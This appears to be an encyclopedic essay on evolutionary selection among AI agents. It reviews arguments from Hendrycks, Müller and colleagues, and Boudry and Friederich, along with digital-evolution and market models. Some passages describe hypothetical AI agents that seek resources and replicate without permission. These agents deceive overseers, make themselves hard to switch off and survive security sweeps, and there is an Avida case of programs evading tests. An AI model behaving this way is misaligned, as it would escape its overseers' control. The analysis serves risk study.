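# Selection pressures among interacting AI agents: persuasion and resource acquisition

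## What selection among AI agents means

Selection is change in a population that happens because some members leave more copies than others. Biologists developed the idea for plants and animals, but it doesn't require the members to be alive, and several researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence. Businesses try out AI systems, keep the ones that bring in customers or save money, and drop the rest. If the systems they keep differ consistently from the ones they drop, the population shifts toward the traits of the ones they keep, whether or not anyone wanted it to.

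The agents discussed here are built on language models. A language model is a program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of text. It stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. An agent is a language model that works over several steps. It reads a task, takes an action such as sending a message or placing an order, reads the result and continues. Much of the difference between agents comes from outside the weights. An agent's developer writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before any user's message ("you are a sales assistant for a furniture shop; be brief; never promise a delivery date"). Many agents also keep a memory, a file of notes from earlier work, and can use tools such as a web browser or a payment account. Two shops can rent the same model and, by writing different prompts, create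 agents that sell in quite different ways.

### The three conditions

In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three principles: individuals differ in form and behaviour (variation), different kinds of individuals survive and reproduce at different rates (differential propagation, or differential fitness), and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). A population evolves while all three hold.

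The evolutionary biologist Lewontin wanted the principles to be general and left the mechanism of inheritance open. Offspring can resemble their parents because of genes or culture. Selection can also occur without scarcity. Two strains of bacteria in a flask with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. So cheap and plentiful computing power would not by itself end selection among AI agents, as long as some kinds of agent multiply faster than others.

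The principles have known gaps. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* explains, Lewontin's first version required offspring to inherit their parents' fitness, while his 1978 version required them to inherit their parents' traits. The later wording suits AI agents better. If a sales agent does well one month because it was selling umbrellas and it rained, its copies will inherit its way of talking to customers but not the success that came from the weather. The same entry reports a counterexample from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which two variants leave the same number of offspring on average, but the population still evolves because one reproduces twice as fast.

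The speed of copying could matter a lot for software. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects that several generations of AI systems could fit into minutes, where a human generation takes decades. Counting copies over a fixed period, rather than per generation, takes this speed into account. Fitness then means the average number of copies an agent of a given variant leaves at the end of the period, counting the agent itself if it survives.

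Software can meet the three conditions and has done so for years in the laboratory. *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism* (Fortuna, 2022) describes Avida, a research platform in which short programs copy themselves instruction by instruction, make occasional errors, and compete for memory and processor time. The programs that replicate fastest take over. Avida's programs carry their own copying instructions, but language-model agents are usually copied by someone else, and it matters a good deal who does the copying.

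### What the copies carry and who makes them

Of the things that can be copied between agents, model weights are copied most faithfully. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that software is easy to duplicate, so developers can spread the high cost of training over millions of running instances. But selection requires variation, and exact copies of one model do not vary. Selection on weights therefore happens between models, as when a developer retires one version and builds on another, or when thousands of businesses change supplier.

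System prompts vary far more. Anyone who can read a prompt can copy it in seconds, and whoever borrows one will often change a few lines. Memories can also pass on learned habits, which genes do not allow. After a month of work, an agent may have a file of notes on which arguments persuade which customers, or a set of small reusable routines, called skills, that it wrote for itself. A second agent given those files starts with habits that the first one learned.

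Published text can multiply even if nobody copies the agent that wrote it. Suppose one agent writes a product description that sells well, and other agents read it and imitate it. The description has then been reproduced, and the population under selection consists of messages. Hammond and colleagues allow that AI systems might evolve through fitter cultural phenomena as well as through fitter individuals.

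Hammond and colleagues attribute the copying to developers, consumers and regulators, whose choices influence which models people use, ban or copy. Hendrycks adds rival firms, since companies with weaker designs will imitate stronger ones. Markets also do much to determine which agents remain available to copy, though they don't copy agents in the same sense. When an agent loses money and its owner switches it off, others have one fewer prompt to borrow. Agents can also make copies themselves, as when one agent writes the instructions for a team of helpers. Disputes about where this leads are largely about whether humans will keep control of the copying and its standards (the breeder scenario) or open competition will determine what gets copied, with no human in control (the ecosystem scenario).

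Hammond and colleagues define selection pressures broadly, as "forces that shape the evolution of systems, whether biological or artificial", by influencing how those systems adapt to the demands of their environment. They consider gradient descent, the training procedure that adjusts a model's weights to reduce its error, the most salient selection pressure on today's strongest systems. But they compare gradient descent on a single agent to the development of one organism, and reserve the comparison with survival and replication for the choices of developers, consumers and regulators. For questions about populations, it is more useful to define a selection pressure narrowly, as a feature of the environment that makes some traits more likely to spread by copying.

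Lewontin recounts an experiment that shows how strongly selection depends on the environment. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues grew RNA molecules in a test tube with the enzyme that replicates them. Without an inhibitor of RNA synthesis, the ordinary molecule and one mutant both doubled every 1.0 minutes. With the inhibitor, the ordinary molecule took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0. The mutation gave a large advantage only when the inhibitor was present.

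Competition alone does not produce selection. Hammond and colleagues separate selection pressures from competitive pressures, which can exist where no adaptation is possible. For example, two agents may bid against each other for the same contract every day for a year, but there is no selection if the results don't affect which agent anyone keeps or copies.

### Processes that resemble selection

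A population of agents can become more deceptive or greedier without selection. One way is individual adaptation, in which an agent changes its own behaviour after feedback. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) describes simulated stock markets in which language-model traders keep a library of strategies and revise it by reflecting on their trades. If such traders bluff more at the end of a run than at the start, they have learned to, because nobody copied the bluffers or removed the other traders. Selection, by contrast, can change a population even if its members learn nothing and don't know which behaviours succeed. The two processes can also combine. If an owner copies the best trader's library into ten new traders, the new traders inherit what it learned.

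The same agent can also behave differently when its setting changes. Fortuna found this even in Avida, where the same program can perform different logical operations depending on the numbers the environment supplies. Likewise, an agent can haggle in a marketplace and be candid at a help desk without having evolved between the two.

Mutation bias is a tendency of the copying step to change what is copied in a particular direction, regardless of success. Suppose a seller asks a language model to write a new variation on a sales prompt every week, and the model tends to add a line of enthusiasm each time. After twenty weeks the prompts would be full of enthusiasm, but they would be just as enthusiastic if the seller had picked each week's starting prompt at random, so sales did not cause the change. To detect such an effect, an experimenter needs a neutral condition, a control run with the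 same copying and rewriting in which success has no influence on which agents leave copies. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) includes a neutral condition alongside its simulated markets.

A trait can also spread through random drift, which is change caused by chance differences in who survives. Drift is strongest in small populations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that philosophers of biology treat drift as a form of sampling that, unlike selection, does not discriminate between variants. In the neutral runs of Pilgrim and colleagues, 20 agents founded each population and a lottery decided which ones disappeared. After 25 rounds, the descendants of only 6.7 founders were left on average. If those founders had happened to be boastful, boasting would have spread by chance. If 2 agents out of 20 exaggerate and exaggeration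 makes no difference to copying, there is a one-in-ten chance that their descendants eventually make up the whole population, since every founder is equally likely to be the last common ancestor. Repeating the experiment helps distinguish drift from selection and mutation bias, because drift can make a trait more common in one run and less common in the next, whereas the other two tend to push every run the same way.

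### How a small advantage grows

The standard way to calculate the effect of selection is the replicator equation. Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, gives the version for separate rounds:

$$x_i' = \frac{x_i \, f_i(x)}{\bar f(x)}$$

Here $x_i$ is type $i$'s share of the population this round, and $x_i'$ is its share in the next. The fitness of type $i$, $f_i(x)$, may depend on the make-up of the population, $x$, and the average fitness is $\bar f(x) = \sum_i x_i f_i(x)$. A type's share grows if its fitness is above average and shrinks if it is below. The types need not be biological. Harper mentions investment strategies, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) notes that at this level of abstraction it makes little difference whether the evolution is biological or cultural.

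In a hypothetical large population of sales agents, 10% exaggerate what their products can do and 90% are truthful. Exaggeration helps slightly, so an exaggerating agent leaves 1.2 copies in the next round for every copy a truthful agent leaves. Average fitness is $0.1 \times 1.2 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.02$, so after one round the exaggerators' share is $0.12 / 1.02$, or 11.8%. The odds, meaning the ratio of exaggerating to truthful agents, are easier to follow because average fitness cancels out. They start at 1 to 9 and grow by a factor of 1.2 each round.

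| Rounds | Odds (exaggerating to truthful) | Share that exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.13 | 11.8% |
| 5 | 0.28 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.69 | 41% |
| 15 | 1.71 | 63% |
| 20 | 4.26 | 81% |
| 30 | 26.4 | 96% |

Exaggerators are in the majority from round 13, yet no agent in this population ever became less truthful, so a test that followed any single agent from beginning to end would detect no change. How alarming the table is depends on the length of a round. Reaching the 81% would take two decades if firms replace their agents once a year, but less than five months if they revise prompts weekly.

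The calculation assumes a large population, exact copying and an advantage that stays at 1.2 forever. The constant advantage is the most doubtful assumption, since customers who have met many exaggerating agents may start to believe less of what agents tell them. If the exaggerators' fitness starts at 1.2 when they are very rare and falls by 0.04 for every ten percentage points of share they gain, it reaches 1, the fitness of the truthful agents, when half the population exaggerates. At that point the exaggerators stop spreading. Biologists call it frequency-dependent selection when a trait's fitness depends on how common the trait is.

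### Selection on a trait, and on whatever comes with it

The replicator equation follows types. To follow the average of a trait, biologists use an equation that George Price, a chemist and science journalist who turned to evolutionary theory, published in 1970. Written with fitness as a number of copies, it is

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w \, \Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

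where $z$ is an agent's value for the trait, $w$ is its fitness, $\bar w$ is average fitness, $\Delta \bar z$ is the change in the average trait from one round to the next, and $\Delta z$ is the difference between an agent and its own copies. The first term is selection: the covariance of fitness and trait, which is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more copies, divided by mean fitness. The second term is transmission, and it collects every change that arises between an original and its copies. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, stresses that the equation predicts nothing by itself. It follows from the definitions alone, and its value is that it marks off exactly which part of a change counts as selection.

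Applied to truthfulness in the same population of sales agents, let $z$ be 1 for a truthful agent and 0 for one that exaggerates, so that the average of $z$ is the truthful share, 0.9. The covariance is the average of $w \times z$ minus the product of the two averages:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w, z) = 0.9 - 1.02 \times 0.9 = -0.018$$

Dividing by the mean fitness of 1.02 gives a change of −0.0176, so the truthful share falls from 90% to 88.2% in one round. This matches the exaggerators' rise to 11.8%.

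Mutation bias can easily be mistaken for selection. Suppose instead that exaggeration gives no advantage and every agent leaves the same number of copies, but the rewriting step turns 2% of truthful prompts into exaggerating ones. The truthful share again falls from 90% to 88.2%. Someone who saw only those two percentages could not tell which process caused the drop.

The opposite mistake is to overlook selection that is present. Exaggerators might keep their 1.2 advantage while the model that rewrites the prompts leans towards honesty and turns 15% of exaggerating copies back into truthful ones. The share of exaggerators would then stay at exactly 10%, even though selection favours them in every round. A steady population is therefore weak evidence that selection is absent. If the firm later switched to a rewriting model without that leaning, the exaggerators would begin to spread.

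The selection term measures the association between a trait and fitness, whatever its cause. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) notes that a third factor could be behind both. Suppose customers like a confident tone but have no taste for exaggeration, and confident agents leave 1.2 times as many copies as hesitant ones. If every exaggerating agent sounds confident and every truthful one hesitates, the covariance between truthfulness and fitness is still −0.018, and truthfulness declines as fast as before. Exaggeration is then a correlated trait, one that changes because it is linked to another trait under selection.

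How far selection shifts a correlated trait depends on how strong the correlation is. If half of the truthful agents also sound confident, the truthful share drops only to 89.2% in the first round. It levels off at about 82%, once the hesitant agents have died out and the confident truthful agents are competing with the exaggerators on equal terms. Agents that have the rewarded trait without the harmful one therefore limit the damage, but the population may not contain any if the same underlying model produces both traits together.

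Such links can be strong in practice. Pilgrim and colleagues found that a market which charged agents for the length of their answers, and ignored whether the answers were right, ended up with agents that were mostly wrong. People who design a competition may know which trait it favors and still be surprised by the other traits that come with it.

Whether competition among AI agents leads to harmful behaviour is therefore at least two questions, one of which concerns persuasion. Where agents depend on an audience of customers, readers or voters, text that makes people agree or buy is likely to be copied more, whether or not it is true. Such text is deceptive only when it relies on statements that contradict the evidence available to the agent. Does selection for persuasion also increase deception as a correlated trait, or do enough agents persuade by telling the truth to prevent that?

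The other question is whether agents that seek resources end up with more copies or fewer. Resource-seeking means gathering money, computing power, energy or influence beyond what an agent's task requires. It can lead to more copies without an audience having to respond to the agent, because running copies takes money and computing power. But an agent can only turn resources into copies if someone lets it or fails to stop it, and an owner who notices an agent taking more than its task needs has a reason to switch it off.

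## The case that competition favours resource-seeking agents

The best-known argument that resource-seeking agents will leave more copies comes from Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, even if nobody sets out to build them that way. Hendrycks thinks people can predict some traits of future AI from the environment in which companies build and use it, without knowing how the systems will work inside, just as biologists had a theory of evolution long before they knew about DNA.

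### How competition could produce selfish AI

Hendrycks expects many AI systems rather than a single dominant one, because a company, an army and a person looking for an assistant want different things and will adapt general-purpose models to suit. Successful designs then spread through imitation, as they did among web browsers. Microsoft gave Internet Explorer a large advantage by preventing users from removing it, but users switched to Google Chrome as more websites failed to work in Explorer. Microsoft's current browser, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. This is a good example of copying without reproduction but a poor one of power-seeking, because Explorer had the stronger market position and Chrome beat it by serving users better.

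The next premise is that competition pushes people to give AIs more power. Suppose a company's AI has produced good advertisements for a year from detailed instructions. The company may find it more efficient to ask for a whole campaign, and later to give the AI a bank account and the authority to hire people. Firms that hold back lose ground to firms that don't, and Hendrycks expects the same of countries and their armies. None of them wants to lose control of AI, but each adopts whatever helps it beat its rivals.

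What wins may be an agent with fewer scruples. Owners attach side-constraints to an agent's goal, such as "don't break the law", and a less responsible company may write "don't get caught breaking the law" instead. The second agent can do everything the first can do and a little more, so Hendrycks expects it to do better in general. How much better depends on enforcement. Suppose that breaking a rule lets an agent leave 1.3 copies in that round instead of 1, and that inspectors delete every agent they catch. If they catch a fraction $p$ of violations, breaking the rule pays whenever

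$$1.3 \times (1 - p) > 1$$

which means whenever $p$ is below about 23%. The premise therefore doesn't require a lawless market, but it does require inspectors who miss more than three-quarters of violations, or penalties milder than deletion.

Hendrycks names several other traits that could help an AI system spread at human expense. One is appearing more useful than it is. People reward AI systems for answers that seem right to them, so a system can gain by telling them what they expect to hear. Another is being hard to switch off. A system tied into a firm's daily operations is more likely to be running a year later than one its owner can shut down easily.

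Power-seeking is the most important trait here. An agent with more money and influence can do more for its owner, and an owner who benefits has a reason to keep the agent and extend its use. This partly answers the objection that owners will switch off agents that take more than their task needs. An owner may not mind if the agent takes the excess from competitors, customers or the public, as long as the owner shares in the proceeds. Conflict with the owner comes later, if the agent also uses its influence to make itself hard to replace.

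"Selfish" is used here as a technical term for behaviour that increases the spread of an organism's or a system's own information, often at the expense of others. Such behaviour requires no motive. One of Hendrycks's examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat both. The fluke doesn't intend this, but flukes that happened to affect ants in this way left more descendants. Similarly, an AI system could behave as though it wanted to spread because the earlier systems people kept were the ones that behaved this way.

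This definition is broad, which makes the conclusion easier to reach. Hendrycks writes that an AI that automates a task and leaves a person jobless is often behaving selfishly without any intent. Competition plainly favours automation that saves money, so it favours some AI that is selfish in this sense. It doesn't follow that competition favours AI that deceives its owner or hoards computing power, which would need separate evidence.

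Hendrycks cites the history of the field as evidence that competition already erodes safety. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Its successors learned to play by themselves, and large language models acquired abilities that their developers hadn't anticipated. Developers gave up transparency for performance at each step, which supports the premise that they adopt whatever performs best. But a system can be hard to understand without seeking resources.

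Hendrycks also describes a feedback loop that would make the process hard to reverse. Selfish systems would persuade their overseers to give them more freedom, or become so embedded in power grids and financial systems that nobody could turn them off safely. Weaker oversight would then let still more selfish systems spread. If AI systems also designed their successors, the original developers' intentions would matter less with every generation. A few developers who built altruistic AI couldn't stop this, because other developers' less altruistic systems would outcompete theirs.

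Hendrycks acknowledges that worldwide coordination could prevent natural selection among AI agents, because selection depends on competition. A single trustworthy laboratory could also prevent it by selling its system cheaply enough to discourage rivals, although Hendrycks considers that highly improbable.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) make a more biological version of the argument in *Evolvable AI: Threats of a New Major Transition in Evolution*. A major transition is a rare step after which evolution works on a new kind of unit, as when single cells gave rise to multicellular organisms. Szathmáry and the evolutionary theorist John Maynard Smith introduced the idea in a 1995 book. The new candidate for such a transition is evolvable AI, which Müller and colleagues define as AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian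 evolution.

They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which humans control the copying, from an ecosystem scenario, in which nobody does. The ecosystem scenario is more dangerous because an AI system could then spread by any means that worked, including taking computing power from people who had other uses for it.

Breeding can also go wrong. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues argue that breeders of complex AI will have to judge it by its observable behaviour, or phenotype, because they can't read its intentions off its internal workings. Behavioural tests are poor at finding rare failures. If an agent does something disastrous once in 10,000 tasks, it has about a 90% chance of completing a 1,000-task test without a disaster. If customers then run 1,000 copies that each do 100 tasks a day, they can expect ten disasters a day. Müller and colleagues add that usefulness and controllability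 are in tension, so a breeder who selects for useful agents may be selecting against controllable ones.

Software could evolve faster than animals for two reasons. An agent could inherit traits that its predecessor acquired, such as habits recorded in memory files, and it could borrow ready-made functions. Bacteria borrow in a similar way through horizontal gene transfer. They pick up working genes from unrelated bacteria, and so can become resistant to a drug without waiting for the right mutation. Müller and colleagues suggest, according to the technology magazine Stuff, that a language model could predict which functions it needs to replicate and survive, then find code that performs them and add it to itself. For example, a capable agent could download a program that rents a server and pays the bill, which a blind search might never assemble.

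The most important step in this argument is that imperfect control creates a selection pressure of its own. Once some agents can copy themselves without permission, each attempt to remove them leaves the ones that were hardest to find. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in the same way.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose 1,000 agents are copying themselves on other people's computers, and ten of them happen to use machines that few people monitor. In each sweep, security teams find and remove 20% of the agents on those machines and 95% of the rest. The survivors double in number between sweeps, and their copies inherit the choice of machine.

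| | Ordinary agents | Hard-to-find agents | Total | Share that is hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first sweep | 990 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| After sweep 1 | 50 | 8 | 58 | 14% |
| After sweep 2 | 5 | 13 | 18 | 72% |
| After sweep 3 | 0.5 | 20 | 21 | 98% |
| After sweep 12 | 0 | 1,407 | 1,407 | 100% |

After two sweeps, the security teams had replaced a population they could control with one they couldn't, even though they could report eliminating 98% of the problem. Survivors double between sweeps, so a high average detection rate doesn't help unless the teams catch more than half of every variant, including those they don't know about.

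The calculation assumes unauthorised copying. In a strict breeder scenario, only the breeder could copy the survivors, so they wouldn't double, and the hard-to-find agents would dwindle from ten to eight to six. Müller and colleagues think that deception could lead from the breeder scenario to one with unauthorised copying. An agent that can mislead people gains leverage over them, which it could use to obtain new abilities, including the ability to replicate with heritable variation. This would be true whether the deception had evolved or had come from training.

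The philosopher Maarten Boudry has replied that AI under human control is more like domesticated animals than wild ones, and that Müller and colleagues overstate how close a dangerous form of evolution is. In response, Müller and colleagues rely on the precautionary principle, arguing that regulators shouldn't wait for certainty when the possible damage includes the collapse of society. This is a reason to act early, but it isn't evidence that the ecosystem scenario will occur.

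It may also be hard to tell which scenario applies. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction useful but doubt that regulators can apply it without measurable thresholds. They propose that a risk assessment should cover both the model's capabilities and whether the whole system around it has the conditions that allow evolution. A firm that lets agents write prompts for other agents, and keeps the prompts that earn the most, falls between the two scenarios because its staff can stop the copying at any time but may never look at what is being selected.

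### Parasites and processor time in digital evolution

Müller and colleagues draw on decades of experiments with evolving computer programs. The ecologist Thomas Ray ran the most famous one, Tierra, and described it in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). Ray wrote a program of 80 instructions that only copied itself, and released it into a block of computer memory. The system occasionally changed an instruction at random, and when the memory filled up, the system removed programs, mostly the oldest and those that made errors. Programs couldn't overwrite one another, but they could read and run one another's instructions.

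Parasites soon appeared in Tierra. One type had only 45 instructions and had lost its copying code, so it used a neighbouring program's. It was little more than half as long as its host, so copying it took less time. Some hosts evolved resistance. Programs that Ray called hyper-parasites appeared later. When a parasite tried to run a hyper-parasite's copying code, the hyper-parasite captured the parasite's processor and made it produce more hyper-parasites. Processor time was the scarce resource, so hyper-parasites were taking resources from other programs, and they drove the parasites to extinction.

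Ray had designed none of this, and programs of a few dozen instructions can't want anything. Tierra is therefore strong evidence for one part of Hendrycks's argument, that exploitation can evolve without a motive. It is much weaker evidence about commercial AI. Tierra's programs had no owners or customers and could persist only by replicating. Each program could use the others' instructions, so exploitation was easy. The parasites exploited other programs inside a simulated computer that Ray controlled, and obtained nothing from Ray or the outside world.

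In Avida, a later platform in which programs compete for memory and processor time, what evolves depends heavily on the rules for allocating that time. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues gave extra processor time to programs that performed logical operations on numbers. The simplest operations doubled a program's speed, and the hardest multiplied it by 32. Programs that could perform the hardest operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When the experimenters rewarded only that operation, it evolved in none of another 50 populations, because its evolution depended on building up from simpler operations that were also rewarded.

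Avida's programs competed for computing power, as Tierra's did, and the winners ended up with much more of it. Competition for a resource favours whatever behaviour brings it in, and in Avida that was mainly doing work the experimenters wanted. Similarly, in a market where customers can recognise good service and pay only for that, an agent that accumulates money may simply be serving customers well.

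One episode in Avida supports the argument about imperfect control more directly. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020) recount it in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of researchers' anecdotes. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, wanted to study evolution without any increase in replication speed. After every mutation, the system tested the new program in a separate environment and eliminated it if it replicated faster than its parent. This worked for a while, but then replication rates began to climb again. The programs had evolved to stop replicating when they recognised the numbers that the test environment supplied, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly outside it.

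Ofria then made the test inputs look like those in the main environment. The programs evolved to choose at random whether to perform the operations that sped them up, so some passed the test by luck. Ofria finally solved the problem by abandoning pre-release tests and continuously monitoring the replication rates of whole lineages in the main environment, eliminating any program that would have outpaced its ancestors. Ofria could see every program and delete any of them, which nobody can do with software that strangers run on their own machines.

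### Which firms and investors survive

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian argued that selection can fill a market with profitable firms even if firms don't maximise profits or try to, because those that make losses go out of business. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where travellers will still be driving later, even though none of them chose it for its petrol stations.

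Alchian argues that a firm needs only positive profits to survive, not the highest possible profits, and that luck plays a large part in which firms make a profit. An agent that takes only what its task needs could therefore persist for a long time among greedier ones, provided it covers its costs. The case that competition favours resource-seeking is stronger where profitable agents expand at the expense of the others.

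Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter built that expansion into their models in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In their theory, firms follow routines for producing, pricing, hiring and investing, and these routines play the role that genes play in biology. Profitable firms invest and grow, so their routines govern a larger share of the industry even if no firm changes its routines. Firms that do badly search for better routines and may imitate successful rivals. Nelson and Winter called the theory "unabashedly Lamarckian", after the biologist who believed that animals pass on traits acquired during life. An agent's prompts and stored skills fit this description well.

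The strongest economic support for the idea that competition favours agents that accumulate resources comes from research on investors. In *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992), Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied which investors end up with the wealth in a market that runs for a very long time. It goes to those whose wealth grows fastest, which depends on how much they save as well as how well they choose their investments.

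Imagine two trading agents that start with equal wealth and always earn the same return. Each round, one keeps 90% of everything it has, including the return, and reinvests it. The other keeps 80%. They pay the remainder to their owners or spend it on something that brings no return, such as extra safety checks. If $R$ is the amount that each unit of invested wealth becomes in a round, the ratio of their wealth after $t$ rounds is

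$$\frac{W_1}{W_2} = \left(\frac{0.9\,R}{0.8\,R}\right)^t = 1.125^t$$

Suppose two agents start with equal wealth and earn the same return, but the first pays out 10% of its wealth each round and the second pays out 20%. The first agent holds 64% of their combined wealth after 5 rounds, 76% after 10 and about 91% after 20. The size of the return doesn't affect these shares, because it multiplies both agents' wealth equally. If the return multiplies wealth by 1.2 before the payout, the first agent grows by 8% a round and the second shrinks by 4%, even though they are equally good at trading. The first agent doesn't have to want to be rich, since a line in its prompt that sets a lower payout would be enough.

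This result holds only under several assumptions, and some of them affect it greatly. One is that the agents reinvest those percentages of their entire wealth. If they instead keep all their capital and reinvest 90% and 80% of their profits, then with a 10% profit rate they grow by 9% and 8% a round. After 20 rounds, the first agent has just 55% of the combined wealth.

Returns must also stay equal as the agents grow. If the larger agent runs out of good investments and its $R$ falls 11% below its rival's, its advantage disappears. Owners and governments must also not intervene. An owner who prefers the agent that pays out 20% can give it more capital, and a government can tax or limit the larger agent. Wealth must also turn into copies that inherit the same rate of reinvestment. A single instance of an agent can run a trading account that holds 91% of the money, so greater wealth doesn't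 necessarily make the agent more common.

Agents that seek resources more aggressively don't always end up with more. For example, a bet might either raise the stake by 80% or cut it by half, with equal chances. The average gain is 15%, so an agent that wants as much as possible might stake all its wealth every time. One win and one loss would leave it with $1.8 \times 0.5 = 0.9$ of its starting wealth. An agent that stakes half its wealth each time would have $1.4 \times 0.75 = 1.05$. Over many rounds the second agent almost certainly overtakes the first, because each result multiplies the wealth left by the previous one. Market selection of this kind therefore favours patient accumulation over reckless betting.

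Blume and Easley later allowed traders to choose how much to save, in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006). In the simplest case, a trader's long-run fate depends on

$$\log \beta - D$$

Here $\beta$ measures patience, as the value the trader places on consumption one period from now relative to consumption today, and $D$ measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the true probabilities. The trader with the highest total survives, and the shares of traders with lower totals shrink towards zero.

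Greater patience can make up for less accurate beliefs. Suppose traders bet repeatedly on a fair coin. One trader, with a $\beta$ of 0.98, knows that the coin is fair and has a total of −0.0202. Another, with a $\beta$ of 0.99, wrongly believes that heads comes up 57% of the time. This error lowers the second trader's total by 0.0099, to −0.0200, which is still higher than the first trader's, so the second trader eventually owns nearly everything. If the same held for AI, an agent could win a market by deferring its payouts even though a rival understood the market better.

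These results require that traders can bet on or insure against every possible outcome, and that the economy's total resources stay within fixed bounds. Blume and Easley show that where such markets are missing, selection can favour different traders, including some with less accurate beliefs. The theory also leaves out owners, who might dismiss a trader. In real markets, funds that pay their investors nothing tend to lose them, which creates selection pressure in the opposite direction.

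### Habits that spread during training

A parallel argument applies to training. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at tasks, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common in this process. It measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers verified it on several training set-ups and models. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments.

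An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, helps explain why. In it, an AI attempts each task either by reasoning about how to get a high score (reward-seeking) or by using a skill specific to the task. The AI comes to use the higher-scoring approach more often, and the more it uses an approach, the faster it improves at it. What it learns in one environment also carries over to similar ones.

Suppose a developer can train a model on 10,000 practice attempts. If all of them are in one environment, the model can perfect a trick that works only there. If the developer spreads them evenly over 100 environments, each local trick gets at most 100 attempts, while a habit that helps everywhere can benefit from all 10,000. In the toy model, even a very rare habit of reward-seeking can become dominant if the training is varied enough, and the rarer the habit is at the start, the more environments this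 takes.

This outcome requires reward-seeking to score better on average than the local skills do, and to carry over between environments at least as well. The model also assumes that getting better at one approach doesn't help with the other, which the post calls "probably pretty unrealistic".

Money, access and computing power are useful for many tasks. *Physics of RL* mentions power-seeking as another habit the same analysis could apply to, if it raises the score in a large enough part of training. But a habit isn't dangerous just because it is useful in many environments. As a commenter on the post pointed out, arithmetic also generalises well. Varied training should favour arithmetic, careful planning and resource-gathering alike, to the extent that each raises the score.

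Experimental results on reward-seeking are mixed so far. Researchers at Apollo and OpenAI took versions of one model from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught each that its grader wanted one thing and its users or another authority wanted something else. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after this kind of training, and didn't find the effect. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't seem to always produce reward-seeking. Neither experiment measured whether models gathered resources.

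Training also selects among computations inside a single AI. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) draws on a model in which cognitive patterns, meaning computations that affect what the AI does, gain or lose influence. This happens without customers keeping or dropping agents, but it can still determine what a market has to choose from. If a developer's training makes a model inclined to gather resources and a thousand shops rent that model, all thousand agents may have the inclination from the start. If they have it to the same degree, competition among the shops can't make it more common, and can't remove it until some shop tries a different prompt or model.

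## The case that human control selects for obedient agents

In *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), Boudry and Friederich reply to Hendrycks. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions but deny that selfish agents follow from them. Selection favours whatever the environment rewards, and the environment for AI consists mostly of people, who want useful systems that do as they are told.

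Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. In the minimal sense, a farmer who decides which cows will breed causes natural selection just as a drought does. Hendrycks needs only this sense to show that AI systems undergo selection. But the expectation that they will be selfish comes from wild animals, which evolved under blind selection, where nobody chooses the survivors for a purpose. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect whether a population evolves, but they think it is crucial to which traits spread.

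Boudry and Friederich's argument is only about selection. It leaves out instrumental convergence, the idea that a capable system will protect itself and gather resources because doing so helps with almost any goal. An agent could seek resources for that reason even if their argument is right.

### Degrees of Darwinism

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) that some populations are more Darwinian than others. Most populations of wild animals are paradigm cases. In a symposium on the book (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), Kim Sterelny notes that the cells of a worker ant are a marginal case. They divide, vary and pass on their differences, but have very little potential to evolve into anything new.

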